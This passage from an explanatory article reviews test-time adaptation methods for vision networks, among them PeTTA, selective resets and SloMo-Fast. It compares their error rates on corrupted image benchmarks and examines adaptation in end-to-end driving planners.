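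This happens because the network learns from its own mistakes. In the toy example, suppose a tenth of the pictures the classifier labels as foxes are really hares. The average of its supposed foxes moves from 0 to 0.4, and the boundary halfway between the two averages moves from 2 to 2.2. The classifier then mistakes more hares for foxes, which moves the fox average further. Eventually the network stops predicting some classes, which researchers call model collapse. After 20 visits, RoTTA labelled almost every animal as a deer and most vehicles as aeroplanes. Hoang and colleagues think a collapsed network can be recovered only by restoring its original weights.

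RDumb restores them at regular intervals. It never collapses, but it also has to start again each time. PeTTA, the researchers' own method, measures how far the average features of each class have moved from their original position:

γ = 1 − exp(−d²)

where d is the distance relative to the original spread of the features. The method then multiplies the teacher's step by 1 − γ and the strength of the pull towards the original weights by γ. If a class average has moved by one standard deviation along a single feature, γ is 0.63, so the step shrinks to 37% of its full size. A second loss keeps the network's predictions close to the original ones.

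TRIBE had a lower error rate than PeTTA on CIFAR-10-C, but on the larger ImageNet-C its error rose from 63.6% to 99.9% over 20 visits, while PeTTA's fell from 65.3% to 60.2%. The researchers do not claim that PeTTA is guaranteed to prevent errors from gradually building up. PeTTA also needs feature statistics from the original training conditions, and staying close to the original network may be a disadvantage when a new condition requires a large adjustment.

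The experiment reused the same test pictures on each visit, whereas a camera takes new ones every night. *IMSE* (2026) describes a more realistic test in which each corruption returns ten times with 5,000 different pictures. The method it proposes remained stable over all ten rounds.

### Resetting or remembering

Later methods try to reset less often or to lose less when they do. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset a network only when its answers become concentrated on a few classes. They average the network's scores over a batch, convert them to probabilities p_c and compute

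C = Σ_c p_c log p_c

With ten classes, C is −2.3 if all are equally likely and −0.5 if one has a probability of 91% and the others 1% each. When C rises above its long-term average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. It resets more layers the further C is above that average. On the hardest version of a benchmark with slowly changing corruptions, Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method.

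On a wildlife camera, this rule could trigger an unnecessary reset. If a herd of zebras spends the afternoon in front of the lens, the network's predictions will be concentrated on one class because they are correct. The rule cannot distinguish this shift in class frequency from the start of a collapse. In *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) base their resets on a different signal, the pattern of changes in the labels that the network assigns.

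In *SloMo-Fast*, Iftee, Hossain and colleagues (2025) object to resets because resetting a network erases knowledge it will need when a condition returns. Their method uses two teachers. The fast teacher adapts to the current condition and stores up to ten features per class from its confident predictions. The slow teacher learns from the class averages of these features. They compared the method with others on corruptions that return in cycles. The table again gives error rates.

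| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective resets (Lim and colleagues) | 19.4% | 40.5% | 56.4% |
| PeTTA | 18.2% | 38.6% | 55.2% |
| LCoTTA | 13.9% | 29.8% | 56.1% |
| ReservoirTTA | 14.6% | 31.4% | 52.4% |
| SloMo-Fast | 12.4% | 26.9% | 51.9% |

Selective resets do worst on all three collections, which supports the objection, though they still do far better than no adaptation. It is less clear that storing information about past conditions helps. ReservoirTTA keeps a separate model for each kind of condition, an approach similar to choosing among a camera's earlier monthly models. LCoTTA stores nothing about past conditions and only restricts the directions in which the weights can change, yet it beats ReservoirTTA on two of the three collections.

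SloMo-Fast's lead is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Iftee and colleagues report an error of 14.6% for their best version on the cyclic CIFAR-10-C test, which would put it level with ReservoirTTA and behind LCoTTA.

### Adapting a network that drives

All these tests use artificially corrupted photographs of single objects. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, applied test-time adaptation to networks that plan a car's path from camera images. Raising such a network's confidence in its predictions about surrounding objects, as the method TENT does, can also raise its confidence in wrong predictions. The researchers therefore added a second signal, which penalises the distance between the car's predicted position and its actual position, known one step later.

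The method changes only about one weight in 10,000, all in layers that rescale the features. After each proposed change, it repeats the previous prediction and keeps the change only if the prediction improves. This takes about 20 milliseconds per frame on average.

UniAD, one of six networks tested, planned paths that deviated from the recorded drive by an average of 0.94 metres with clean images and 1.38 metres with severe artificial noise. Adaptation reduced the deviation with noise to 1.25 metres. The share of planned paths that led to a collision rose from 0.29% to 0.95% with noise and fell to 0.72% with adaptation.

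On average over the six networks, adaptation recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in collisions. The average for path accuracy falls to 25% without one network, which recovered 95% of a loss of only about two centimetres. For artificial snow, the six networks recovered 26% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 20% of the increase in collisions.

The second signal may be weaker on a real road. A person was driving in these recordings, so the car's actual position showed what a competent driver did. A car that follows its own plan ends up roughly at the predicted position, even if the plan was bad. Fang and colleagues also ran five networks on ten routes in a simulator where the network controls the car. The overall driving score improved for all five, and for one the number of routes with a collision fell from seven to four. These differences are uncertain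 with only ten routes, and where several settings were available, the researchers reported the one with the best score after adaptation.

We can learn little from the experiments about returning conditions, because the researchers restored the original weights at the start of every recorded scene. This prevents errors from building up over weeks of driving, but it also means the network has to adapt to fog from scratch each time. The researchers leave open when a car should start, pause and resume adaptation.

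In one test, they distorted the contrast more and more over ten frames and then less and less over the next ten, without resetting the network, which came closer to a returning condition. Averaged over five networks, adaptation reduced the path error by 10% and collisions by 16%. These figures combine both halves of the sequence. Separate figures for the second half would help show whether a network that has adapted to poor contrast drives better or worse as the picture clears.
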